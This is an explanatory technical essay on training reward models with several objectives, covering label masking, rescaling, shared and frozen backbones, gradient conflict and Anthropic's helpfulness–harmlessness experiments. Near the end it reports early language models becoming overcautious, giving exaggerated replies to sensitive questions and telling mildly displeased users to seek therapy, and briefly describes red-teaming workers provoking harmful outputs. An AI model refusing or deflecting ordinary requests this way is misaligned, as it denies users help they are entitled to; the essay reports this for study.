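Few datasets rate every attribute a developer cares about, so developers merge several. Most responses in the merged set then lack some ratings. The standard solution is a mask $m_{ik}$, which is 1 if response $i$ has a rating for attribute $k$ and 0 if it doesn't:

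$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\, m_{ik}\, \big(r_k(x_i,y_i) - a_{ik}\big)^2$$

Suppose annotators gave a response 3 for helpfulness and never rated its safety, and the model predicts 2.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. With equal weights, the masked squared-error loss is 0.25. If the developer had entered zero for the missing safety rating, the loss would be 1.25, and the safety head would be trained to score the response as unsafe.

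In its guide to training this kind of model, NVIDIA merges two datasets, Open Assistant and HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. The training command lists nine attributes, but HelpSteer rates only five. To handle the missing ratings, a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, sets a mask value of −100, which no annotator could give, and the loss skips any rating recorded with that value.

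A head whose labels are all masked learns nothing, but it still outputs a number. This may explain why the released Nemotron-4 reward model outputs nine numbers, according to NVIDIA's model page, while the technical report describes only five attributes. If the other four outputs are left over from the older format, they carry no information.

Zhang and colleagues train a model with a preference head and attribute heads. They compute each head's loss only on that head's own dataset, so they don't need explicit masks.

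ArmoRM's training data shows how uneven a merged dataset can be. Its 19 attributes come from eight datasets. The developers kept similar attributes separate because the raters had followed different instructions. For example, helpfulness as rated by people for HelpSteer is a separate attribute from helpfulness as rated by GPT-4 for UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback supplies five ratings for each of 240,000 examples. Safety has a single attribute, with 30,000 yes-or-no labels from the BeaverTails dataset, or about 1.6% of all the ratings. If the developers had trained the backbone and counted every rating equally, safety would have had very little influence on the features. They could have corrected for this by using a larger $\lambda$ for safety or sampling the safety data more often.

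Masking can't supply the missing labels, and this matters for conflict pairs. In ArmoRM's data, the responses with a safety label have no helpfulness rating. When ArmoRM scores a full answer to a dangerous request, its helpfulness heads extrapolate from the prompts in the other datasets. Datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF don't have this gap, because annotators judged the same responses for both helpfulness and safety.

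### Why the labels need a common scale

HelpSteer's ratings run from 0 to 4, UltraFeedback's run from 1 to 10, and BeaverTails' labels are only true or false. Wang and colleagues converted them all to a scale from 0 to 1 before fitting ArmoRM's heads.

Without this step, the attribute with the widest scale would dominate the training of a shared backbone. Suppose two heads are each wrong by a tenth of their range. The squared error is 0.01 (0.1²) on a 0-to-1 scale and 0.81 (0.9²) on a 1-to-10 scale, which is 81 times as large.

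A common range doesn't fully solve the problem, because ratings can be bunched together within it. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and coherence both run from 0 to 4, but most responses are coherent, so the standard deviation is 0.65 for coherence and 1.27 for helpfulness. A model that predicted the average rating every time would have almost four times as much squared error on helpfulness as on coherence. Dividing each attribute's ratings by their standard deviation, or adjusting $\lambda_k$, would even this out.

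The scale of the scores also matters when a developer adds them together. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents software for studying the internals of reward models, compared ArmoRM with a single-score model called Skywork. The average gap between two responses' scores was 4 to 10 points for Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. If a developer added the two models' scores without rescaling them, Skywork's scores would determine nearly every ranking.

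### Training the backbone through all the heads

In the HelpSteer2 and Nemotron-4 reward models, the losses from all five heads update the backbone's weights. NVIDIA's team needed little data for this training. The HelpSteer2 dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and the team trained on it for two passes. The team focused on quality and discarded about half of the annotations it collected.

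In June 2024, the HelpSteer2 model built on Nemotron-4 340B scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the highest result at that point, and the one built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8%. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. The Nemotron model ranked 91.5% of the safety pairs correctly and the Llama model 92.8%, although none of their five attributes is safety. Wang and colleagues suggest that helpful responses may tend to be safe.

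These scores are weak evidence of how well a shared backbone handles conflicting objectives. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so two of the five heads learned almost the same thing.

A later NVIDIA experiment tested whether the additional heads were useful. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone, both starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct:

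| RewardBench category (%) | Five attributes | Helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| Chat-Hard | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Reasoning | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Overall | 92.4 | 93.0 |

NVIDIA had argued in the Nemotron-4 report that predicting several attributes helps a reward model distinguish helpfulness from length. Any such benefit didn't show up in the overall score. The team noted that with a single attribute there was "no longer a concern" that the objectives might conflict.

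The 0.6-point difference isn't clear evidence of interference. The five-attribute model's ranking depends on a weighted sum of its scores, and poor weights could lower its accuracy even if training the heads together hadn't made any of them worse. The two models also used different learning rates. A better test would compare the helpfulness-only model with the five-attribute model's helpfulness head on helpfulness labels.

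### Fitting heads to a frozen backbone

ArmoRM's developers instead froze the backbone, an 8-billion-parameter model that several of them had earlier helped to train with the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons. They ran every training response through it once, saved the features, and fitted the 19 heads by ordinary linear regression on a CPU. They then kept the backbone and heads fixed and used ten preference datasets to train a small network that sets each head's weight in the combined score for each prompt.

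ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, an average that also includes some older test sets. The original Bradley–Terry model scored 83.6%, and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model scored 89.3%. ArmoRM was more accurate than the original model on reasoning (97.3% versus 86.4%) and safety (92.2% versus 87.8%), but less accurate on ordinary chat (96.9% versus 99.4%).

Since the backbone never changed, its features must already have contained the information behind these gains, and the original single head wasn't using it well. But Wang and colleagues didn't report a result for the attribute heads without the weighting network. That network was trained on a large amount of preference data, including 80,000 pairs from a mathematical reasoning dataset, so it may account for much of the improvement.

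Freezing the backbone also affects how to interpret measurements of ArmoRM's internals. *reward-lens* applies a model's final scoring step to its earlier layers and records where the score gap between two responses first reaches half its final size. This happens about 90% of the way through Skywork's network, but earlier in ArmoRM's, at a depth that varies much more from one pair of responses to another. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's multi-objective design. But fitting ArmoRM's heads didn't change any of those layers, so the design can only have changed how the scoring step uses their outputs. The two backbones were also trained differently, which could explain part of the difference.

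### Why interference needs trainable shared weights

With a frozen backbone, each term of the total loss contains the weights of only one head:

$$\mathcal{L}(w_1,\dots,w_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k L_k(w_k)$$

Changing the helpfulness head has no effect on the safety term, so the weights that minimise the sum are the same ones that minimise each term separately. For squared error, the solution has an explicit formula. Let $\Phi_k$ be a matrix whose rows are the features of the responses labelled for attribute $k$, and let $a_k$ be the list of their ratings. As long as the inverse exists, the best head is

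$$w_k = (\Phi_k^\top \Phi_k)^{-1}\Phi_k^\top a_k$$

The formula doesn't depend on $\lambda_k$ or on any other attribute's labels, so fitting ArmoRM's 19 heads together or one at a time would give the same model.

The earlier example of a refusal and a full answer shows the difference that a trainable backbone makes. The refusal, response A, was rated 1 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, and the full answer, response B, was rated 3 and 0. Suppose the backbone produces one feature, equal to 1 for A and 2 for B. The best helpfulness weight is (1 × 1 + 2 × 3) / (1 + 4) = 1.4, and the best safety weight is (1 × 4 + 2 × 0) / (1 + 4) = 0.8. Fitting both heads at once gives the same weights.

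If the backbone is trained too, the two losses can push A's feature in opposite directions. The model predicts 1.4 for A's helpfulness, which is too high, so the helpfulness loss pushes the feature down. It predicts 0.8 for A's safety, which is far too low, so the safety loss pushes the feature up. Moving the feature either way makes one of the predictions worse, at least until the heads adjust. A real backbone has thousands of features and can often satisfy both heads, but conflict is possible only because both losses can change the same weights.

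The result for frozen backbones holds only if the heads share no weights beyond the backbone and no loss terms. It would not hold if the heads shared a hidden layer on top of the backbone, or if they were trained with a Bradley–Terry loss on the weighted total of their scores. Some training settings can also link the heads slightly. For example, a developer who stops training when the total validation loss is lowest may stop too early for one head and too late for another.

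If the backbone is frozen, training one head can't change the features that the other heads use. This protects each attribute from the others as well as separate models do, while still needing only one pass per response. However, training on one attribute also can't improve the features for another, so positive transfer is impossible. If the backbone's earlier training discarded information that a safety head needs, training the head won't recover it.

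### Deeper heads on frozen and trainable backbones

A more powerful head can make up for some of what a frozen backbone lacks. Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference Optimization for Review Question Generation Improves Writing Quality* while building IntelliAsk, a language model that writes questions about scientific papers as a peer reviewer would. Its reward model judges each question on three yes-or-no attributes: whether answering it takes real effort, whether it cites evidence from the paper, and whether it is grounded in the paper's content. The training and test data came from 572 questions that experts had labelled on all three attributes, so the researchers needed neither masks nor rescaling. They trained each head with a cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability on the correct label, and summed the three losses.

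The backbone was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers compared a standard multilayer perceptron head (a small network of fully connected layers) with a small transformer head. The transformer head cuts the feature vector into segments, processes them as a short sequence and pools the result. The researchers also varied how many final tokens they pooled to get the feature vector. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three attributes.

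| Head | Tokens pooled | Frozen backbone (%) | Trainable backbone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | No pooling | 62 | 63 |
| Perceptron | Last 50 | 65 | 67 |
| Transformer | No pooling | 69 | 70 |
| Transformer | Last 50 | 72 | 73 |
| Transformer | Last 128 | 71 | 72 |

Switching to the transformer head added 6 or 7 points and pooling the last 50 tokens added 3 or 4, while training the backbone added only 1 or 2. Sharma and colleagues chose to keep the backbone frozen, use the transformer head and pool the last 50 tokens. Training the heads this way took less than half an hour on one GPU.

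The head may have mattered so much because gpt-oss-20b had never been trained as a reward model. ArmoRM's backbone had been, which probably made it easier to extract the relevant information with linear heads.

The gains from training the backbone are too small to interpret with confidence. With the transformer head and 50 tokens, training the backbone raised accuracy from 70% to 71% on effort and from 76% to 78% on evidence, and left grounding at 70%. Even if the researchers had tested on all 572 questions, one percentage point would be fewer than six questions per attribute. With the perceptron and no pooling, grounding fell from 61% to 60%. This drop could be due to interference or chance. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to repeat the runs and train the backbone on grounding alone.

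## How can one objective damage another inside shared weights?

In a multi-head model with a trainable backbone, the helpfulness and safety losses both change the shared weights. Whether one objective damages the other depends on how their updates combine.

### What happens in one training step

Let $L_h$ and $L_s$ be the helpfulness and safety losses, with equal weight in the total. Let $g_h$ and $g_s$ be their gradients with respect to the backbone's weights $\theta$. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. With a learning rate of $\eta$, one step of gradient descent makes three updates:

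$$w_h \leftarrow w_h - \eta\,\nabla_{w_h} L_h, \qquad w_s \leftarrow w_s - \eta\,\nabla_{w_s} L_s, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g_h + g_s)$$

Each head receives only its own gradient, while the backbone receives the sum. For a small step, the backbone's update changes the safety loss by

$$\Delta L_s \approx -\eta\, g_s^\top (g_h + g_s) = -\eta\left(\lVert g_s\rVert^2 + g_s^\top g_h\right)$$

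The squared length $\lVert g_s\rVert^2$ measures how much the safety gradient lowers the safety loss, and the dot product $g_s^\top g_h$ measures the effect of the helpfulness gradient on that loss. If the dot product is positive, training on helpfulness also lowers the safety loss. If it is negative enough to make the sum in brackets negative, the step raises the safety loss, which can happen only if the helpfulness gradient is longer than the safety gradient. A small step can't raise both losses, because their total falls by $\eta\lVert g_h+g_s\rVert^2$.

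Suppose the backbone has just two weights:

| | Mild conflict | Severe conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness gradient | (1, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Safety gradient | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Dot product | −1 | −3 |
| Sum of the gradients | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Change in helpfulness loss | −4η | −6η |
| Change in safety loss | −1η | +1η |

In the mild conflict both losses fall, but the safety loss falls only half as far as it would alone (a fall of 2η). In the severe conflict the safety loss rises. The backbone gets the same update, (2, 1), in both cases, so a developer who records only the combined gradient can't tell whether safety is improving.

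These figures leave out the update to the safety head, which lowers the safety loss and can offset some of the damage. They also assume plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's update, which changes the exact condition.

A single bad step isn't interference, because later steps can reverse it. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting whenever their dot product is negative, a definition that covers both columns of the table. They argue that conflict alone is not harmful, but becomes so when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply, a combination they call the "tragic triad".

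The formula above treats the loss as a straight slope, so it is less accurate when the loss curves sharply. Suppose the safety loss has a curvature of 10 in every direction. The step (2, 1) then adds ½ × 10 × 5 × η², or 25η², to the change in the safety loss. In the mild conflict, the step still lowers the safety loss by 0.0075 at a learning rate of 0.01, but raises it by 0.15 at a learning rate of 0.1. A learning rate that suits one objective can therefore be too high for the other.

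### Conflicting labels don't always produce conflicting gradients

Even on a conflict pair, the two gradients may agree. Take the earlier pair, in which the full answer B is more helpful and the refusal A is safer, and let $\delta$ again be B's feature vector minus A's. With linear heads and the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradients with respect to $\delta$ are

$$\nabla_\delta L_h = -p_h\, w_h, \qquad \nabla_\delta L_s = p_s\, w_s$$

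where $p_h$ and $p_s$ are the probabilities that the two heads give to the wrong order. Their dot product is $-p_h p_s\, w_h^\top w_s$, so its sign depends on how the heads are oriented.

If the two heads point in roughly opposite directions, $w_h^\top w_s$ is negative and both losses push the features of A and B apart in roughly the same direction, so the conflict pair causes no trouble. If the heads point in similar directions, the gradients conflict. Similar heads are likely when the more helpful response is also the safer one in most of the training data, as Wang and colleagues suspected of HelpSteer2. A few conflict pairs would then work against the features learned from the rest of the data. With opposed heads, the gradients conflict instead on pairs where both labels favour the same response.

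This calculation covers the features of one pair, but the backbone uses the same weights for every prompt, so a helpfulness example about cooking can also change the features of a request for a weapon. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, showed that a difference in inputs can be enough for one task to harm another. They trained a model with one shared feature on simulated regression tasks that had nearly identical solutions. When the second task's inputs varied in different directions from the first's, a small amount of data from the second task made the model worse at the first, while a large amount made it better. The inputs in ordinary helpfulness data and adversarial safety data often differ in this way.

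### When the backbone has too few features

The two heads' gradients can conflict for part of training, and the shared backbone can still end up working well for both. If the backbone is too small, though, no setting of its weights works well for both heads. An exact example with linear models shows why.

Let $u$ and $v$ be two uncorrelated inputs, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The helpfulness target is $u$ and the safety target is $v$. The backbone can produce only one feature, $z = au + bv$, scaled so that $a^2+b^2=1$. The best helpfulness head multiplies $z$ by $a$ and leaves an average squared error of $1-a^2$. The best safety head multiplies it by $b$ and leaves $1-b^2$. The total is

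$$(1-a^2) + (1-b^2) = 2 - 1 = 1$$

| Backbone | Helpfulness error | Safety error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature, $u$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One shared feature, $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One shared feature, $v$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two shared features, $u$ and $v$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two separate models with one feature each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a single shared feature, the total error is 1 whichever feature is chosen. Using separate models removes the error, and so does adding a second shared feature. The separate models do better than the shared model with one feature because they have twice as many features in total, and a fair comparison has to account for this difference.

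Now suppose safety is the exact opposite of helpfulness, so the targets are $u$ and $-u$. One shared feature is enough, because the helpfulness head can multiply it by 1 and the safety head can multiply it by −1, which makes both errors zero. Wu and colleagues make the same point about their model, where two tasks whose solutions point in exactly the same or exactly opposite directions can share a feature because each task's head can set the sign.

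More generally, if two targets with unit variance have a correlation of $\rho$, the best shared feature leaves a total error of $1-|\rho|$. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so the error would be 0.06. The error is largest when the attributes are uncorrelated and falls to zero when they are perfectly opposed, but perfectly opposed labels are the worst case for a scalar model trained on mixed data.

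Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that in a linear model with $k$ independent targets, every head can reach its best possible error at the same time if there are at least $k$ shared features. With fewer features, the model can only approximate the targets, and improving one prediction can require giving up accuracy on another. They note that a wide enough non-linear network can also fit every target at once.

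By this count, a real backbone such as ArmoRM's has plenty of room, with 4,096 features for 19 heads. But the count covers only the last layer. The earlier layers have to compute useful features for every attribute from limited data and training time, and the linear theory doesn't show how large a transformer must be to do that.

Wu and colleagues found signs of a capacity problem in a small language network, an LSTM, trained on six text classification tasks. The best separate model for classifying questions by type had a width of 100 and was 85.7% accurate, while a shared model of the same width was 78.7% accurate. Accuracy at telling subjective sentences from objective ones also fell, from 91.5% to 89.5%, although the separate model for that task was twice as wide as the shared one. Accuracy on customer reviews, however, rose from 73.2% to 78.7% with sharing.

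Richer features help a reward model less when it has only one output. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the avoidable loss of such a model into two parts. One part comes from features that fail to distinguish responses people judge differently, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The other comes from preferences that no single score can fit, and it tends to grow because richer features expose more of the disagreement. In the paper's simplest example, no single score fits because annotators prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, each with a probability of two thirds.

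The additional features needn't worsen the scorer's best possible fit, because it could ignore them, but they can't resolve the disagreement between labels. Separate heads can resolve it if it comes from pooling two sets of labels that are each internally consistent.

### Gradient surgery and loss weights

Yu and colleagues proposed to remove the conflicting part of each gradient before adding the gradients together. Their method, PCGrad, leaves the gradients alone if their dot product is zero or positive. If it is negative, PCGrad projects each gradient onto the plane at right angles to the other:

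$$g_h' = g_h - \frac{g_h^\top g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s, \qquad g_s' = g_s - \frac{g_s^\top g_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert^2}\,g_h$$

In the severe conflict, the helpfulness gradient (3, 0) becomes (3, 0) + 1.5 × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5). The safety gradient (−1, 1) becomes (−1, 1) + ⅓ × (3, 0) = (0, 1). The combined gradient is (1.5, 2.5), and a small step now lowers both losses. Doubling the weight of the safety loss has a similar effect:

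| Method | Combined gradient | Change in helpfulness loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | −6η | +1η |
| PCGrad | (1.5, 2.5) | −4.5η | −1η |
| Safety loss counted twice | (1, 2) | −3η | −1η |

The similarity arises because PCGrad's combined gradient is a weighted sum of the original gradients. Substituting the projections into the sum gives $\tfrac{4}{3}g_h + \tfrac{5}{2}g_s$ here. With two objectives, PCGrad therefore amounts to choosing new loss weights at each step where the gradients conflict. It raises both weights, by a larger factor for the objective with the shorter gradient.

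PCGrad cannot add capacity to the shared weights. In the one-feature example, once both heads are at their best values, the two gradients are equal in length and exactly opposite, so their plain sum and both projections are zero. PCGrad can also stall when gradients are exactly opposite but the plain sum would still make progress. For example, gradients of (3, 0) and (−1, 0) add up to (2, 0), but PCGrad reduces both to zero. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this case and expect it to be rare in practice, because each training batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradients.

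With more than two objectives, the order of the projections matters, so PCGrad shuffles it. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) suggests that, because this shuffling is important, removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right. It also argues that PCGrad's behaviour is hard to analyse because the method doesn't optimise a clearly defined objective at each step.

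Yu and colleagues reported strong results for PCGrad. On an image classification problem with 20 tasks, a shared network with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for independently trained networks. Adding PCGrad to a more elaborate shared design raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, which is better evidence for the method because the design stayed the same. In simulated robot control, PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in one benchmark and about 70% of the 50 tasks in another. A standard shared network and a network with several heads each learned fewer than half of the tasks in both benchmarks. Separate heads evidently didn't prevent interference in the robot controller's shared layers.

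Two later studies questioned whether methods of this kind beat well-tuned ordinary training. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them, including PCGrad, with simply adding up the losses. On image classification and robot control, none consistently did better than the plain sum once the researchers added standard techniques against overfitting and instability. The researchers suggest that the specialised methods may work partly by reducing overfitting, which a developer can do with less computation.

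In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues trained transformers to translate English into two languages at once. They varied each language's share of the training data from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying the loss weights, and plotted the resulting trade-off between the two losses. PCGrad and the other specialised multi-task methods gave results on the same curve. In most training runs, the weights set by these methods barely changed, so the methods were in effect using fixed weights.

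The specialised methods were also slower, because computing a separate gradient for each language cut training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Xin and colleagues used the same computing time to train a transformer four times as deep with ordinary fixed loss weights, which improved the whole trade-off curve. Extra capacity can therefore improve both objectives, which changing the loss weights can't do because it only selects a point on the curve.

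They also warn that researchers comparing training methods often try only a few widely spaced learning rates. In their simulations, the choice of which three learning rates to try changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. Apparent interference may therefore disappear if the developer tunes the shared model's learning rate as carefully as those of the separate models.

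Hu and colleagues prove that when a linear model has too few shared features, minimizing a weighted sum of the losses may miss some of the best compromises, whatever fixed weights are used. In their illustration, three targets share one feature, and no set of weights leads to the most balanced solution. The two-target example has a milder version of the problem. If helpfulness has a weight of 1.1 and safety a weight of 1, the best single feature is $u$, which serves helpfulness perfectly and safety not at all. The even split is optimal only when the weights are exactly equal, and then every other split is just as good.

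Researchers have done little of this testing on multi-head reward models. One exception is *ProSocialAlign* (2025), which applies the method to a multi-attribute reward model that guides a language model as it writes. It computes a gradient for each attribute, checks every pair for negative cosine similarity and corrects conflicts as PCGrad does, on the grounds that summing the losses can reduce performance when attributes conflict. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) offers more direct evidence of interference, including in individual neurons, but it studies models trained on a combined objective and does not compare multi-head designs.

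When a reward model has two heads, it is easier to tune the loss weights and learning rate first. If one attribute still does worse than in a separate model, recording $\lVert g_h\rVert$, $\lVert g_s\rVert$ and $g_h \cdot g_s$ on a sample of batches would show whether conflicting gradients are a likely cause. This takes much less compute than correcting the gradients at every step.

### Penalising overlap between the heads

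A different approach changes the heads' outputs rather than their gradients. *ODIN* (2024), by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, uses it to stop a reward model from favouring long answers. The model has one backbone and two linear heads, one for quality and one for length, and it learns from ordinary comparisons. Writing $r_Q$ and $r_L$ for the two scores, $\Delta$ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and $\ell$ for the number of tokens, the loss is

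$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta r_Q + \Delta r_L) + \lambda_L\big(|\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell)\big) + \lambda_O\,|w_Q^\top w_L|$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss on the sum of the scores. In the second, $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch, which ODIN computes separately for the chosen and the rejected responses. This term pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero, and the correlation between the length score and length towards one. The third term pushes the two heads' weights towards being at right angles to each other. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy both penalties, so ODIN fixes the scale of the weights to prevent this. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality score in reinforcement learning.

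The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 22,000 comparisons. Rank correlation between the score and length fell from 0.42 in an ordinary reward model to about 0.01 in ODIN. Overall accuracy slipped from 70.1% to 69.2%, but the average hides a larger shift:

| Reward model | Accuracy, chosen response longer (%) | Accuracy, rejected response longer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8 | 39.3 |
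| ODIN without the right-angle penalty | 83.3 | 44.8 |
| ODIN | 82.4 | 45.4 |

The ordinary reward model did worse than chance when the better response was the shorter one. ODIN was still below chance on those pairs, so removing the correlation with length didn't make its scores a reliable measure of quality. However, GPT-4 rated language models trained with ODIN higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model at nearly all of the response lengths compared.

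The same penalties might partly protect helpfulness and safety from each other. Heads at right angles have $w_h^\top w_s = 0$, so for any one pair of responses, the two losses would push the features in unrelated directions. The losses could still interfere through the backbone weights that different prompts share, and keeping the heads at right angles would prevent closely related attributes from sharing a feature. The correlation penalty would be harder to justify. ODIN treats length as a distraction to remove from the quality score, but some answers are helpful because they are safe, so forcing the helpfulness and safety scores to be uncorrelated would make at least one of them less accurate.

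### Conflict while training the language model

Even perfect reward models can't prevent objectives from conflicting in the next stage, reinforcement learning. The language model is then the shared network, and its one set of weights has to produce responses that score well on every objective.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for this stage. Let $r_m$ be the reward for objective $m$ and $s$ the combined score that the language model is trained to increase. For one small update of size $\eta$, with a penalty for drifting from the current model, the average reward for objective $m$ changes by approximately

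$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_y(r_m, s)\big]$$

where the covariance is over the responses that the language model currently gives to a prompt, and the average is over prompts. An objective improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on that objective.

The earlier ratings show how training can reduce helpfulness. The refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, and the full answer scores 3 and 0. With equal weights, their combined scores are 2.5 and 1.5. If the language model gives each response half the time, the covariance with the combined score is −0.5 for helpfulness and +1 for safety, so training makes the model safer but less helpful. A second reward backbone wouldn't prevent this because the ratings would stay the same.

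The effect can also reverse during training. Suppose the language model sometimes gives a third response, with general information but no dangerous details. This response is rated 2.4 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, so its combined score is 3.2. Once training has made the full answer rare, the main choice is between this response and the refusal. The covariance for helpfulness is then positive, and helpfulness starts to rise.

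Lu and Jiang trained three small language models to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly, testing ten ways of balancing these objectives, including one of their own. In 19 of the 30 runs, one objective fell well below its peak while another improved, and the one that fell was always accuracy. One model finished at 53.5% accuracy when accuracy was the only objective, but at 35.9% when trained on a plain weighted sum of all three. Accuracy also slipped from its peak when trained alone, but by much less, so most of the drop came from combining the objectives.

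Interference depended heavily on the model. Of the 19 affected runs, 18 were on two versions of Qwen2.5. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum caused interference. Methods that adjust gradients did not reliably solve the problem, and interference also appeared when the gradients did not strongly conflict. The covariance rule doesn't fully explain the results either. Accuracy had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of the maths prompts, yet it still fell from its peak. Lu and Jiang point out that the rule predicts only the next update, not where training will end.

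Their method raises an objective's weight when its covariance drops below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy on the Qwen2.5 base model rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, but responses became somewhat less concise. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so giving it a high weight from the start might have achieved part of the gain.

The same conflict can arise when language models are trained without a reward model. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train language models directly on preference pairs, with a separate loss for each objective. They adapt a method, related to PCGrad, that looks for an update close to the weighted gradient but better for the worst-off objective. They found that this correction can go too far in language models, where the gradients are noisy and the developer may have deliberately given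 one objective a low weight. Their version caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the developer chose. It achieved better trade-offs than existing methods on summarisation and safety tasks across three model families.

The conflict may be concentrated in certain parts of the network. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that gradients from chat and maths often conflicted during reinforcement learning, but the frequency and size of the conflict varied a lot between modules. Its method therefore corrects the gradients in each module separately, on the grounds that correcting the whole network at once can be too cautious.

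Objectives do not always conflict at this stage. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave one language model several output heads and trained each on preference pairs for a different objective. As in a multi-head reward model, each head received only its own gradient, and the backbone received a weighted sum. They report that several objectives improved together with limited interference. These heads predict the next word rather than a score, so the result shows that the arrangement can work, but not how accurate a multi-head reward model would be.

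A developer can tell the two problems apart by testing the reward model on held-out helpfulness and safety labels before reinforcement learning begins. If the shared model is less accurate on one attribute than a well-tuned separate model of the same size, the shared backbone may be the cause. If both scores are accurate but the language model still becomes less helpful, the fix is to change how the developer combines the scores or trains the language model.

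## What happens when one reward model learns from both helpfulness and safety data?

A reward model with a single output can learn from helpfulness and safety data together, but it usually ranks response pairs of each type less accurately than a model trained on that type alone. The main evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in 2022 and a University of Copenhagen experiment in June 2026. Both tested single-output models trained on mixed data, so their results don't show how sharing a backbone affects accuracy when each attribute has its own output.

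### How Anthropic collected the two datasets

Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons in multi-turn conversations. At each turn, a crowdworker chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful response on the helpfulness task and the more harmful response on the harmlessness task, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while harmlessness conversations tended to get worse.

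*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the harmlessness task in more detail. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The 324 workers picked their own topics and tried to make the model misbehave, usually over one to four turns. Offering them two responses doubled their chances of getting a harmful one and also produced a labelled pair. The workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful, and about 50 of them made about 80% of the attacks.

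In an early version of the task, workers chose the less harmful response. Some found it confusing to reward good behaviour while trying to provoke bad behaviour, and they made mistakes. When workers chose the more harmful response instead, the reward model could learn what to avoid from conversations that had turned bad, but those conversations contained few examples of an excellent reply to a dangerous request. Bai and colleagues wanted the language model to explain why a request was harmful and try to talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". In their data, however, a flat refusal was probably enough for a high score.

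During reinforcement learning, this led many of the project's early language models to give the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they told users who expressed mild displeasure to seek therapy. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They partly solved the problem by including more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

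### Why accuracy can fall below chance

In their main experiment on mixtures, Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on data that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so differences in accuracy couldn't come from the amount of data. They then tested each model on held-out comparisons of both kinds.

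Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would rank about half of the pairs correctly, so these models must have learned something that reliably favors the wrong answer. It was probably a preference for full, willing answers, which usually win in the helpfulness data but are often the harmful ones on red-team prompts.

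Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose 60% of the harmlessness pairs contain a willing answer and a refusal, and the label favours the refusal. A model trained on helpfulness ranks the willing answer first in 90% of these pairs and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.26$$

The model still contains useful information about harm, since reversing all of its rankings would raise its accuracy to 74%.

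### Changing the mixture and the loss weights

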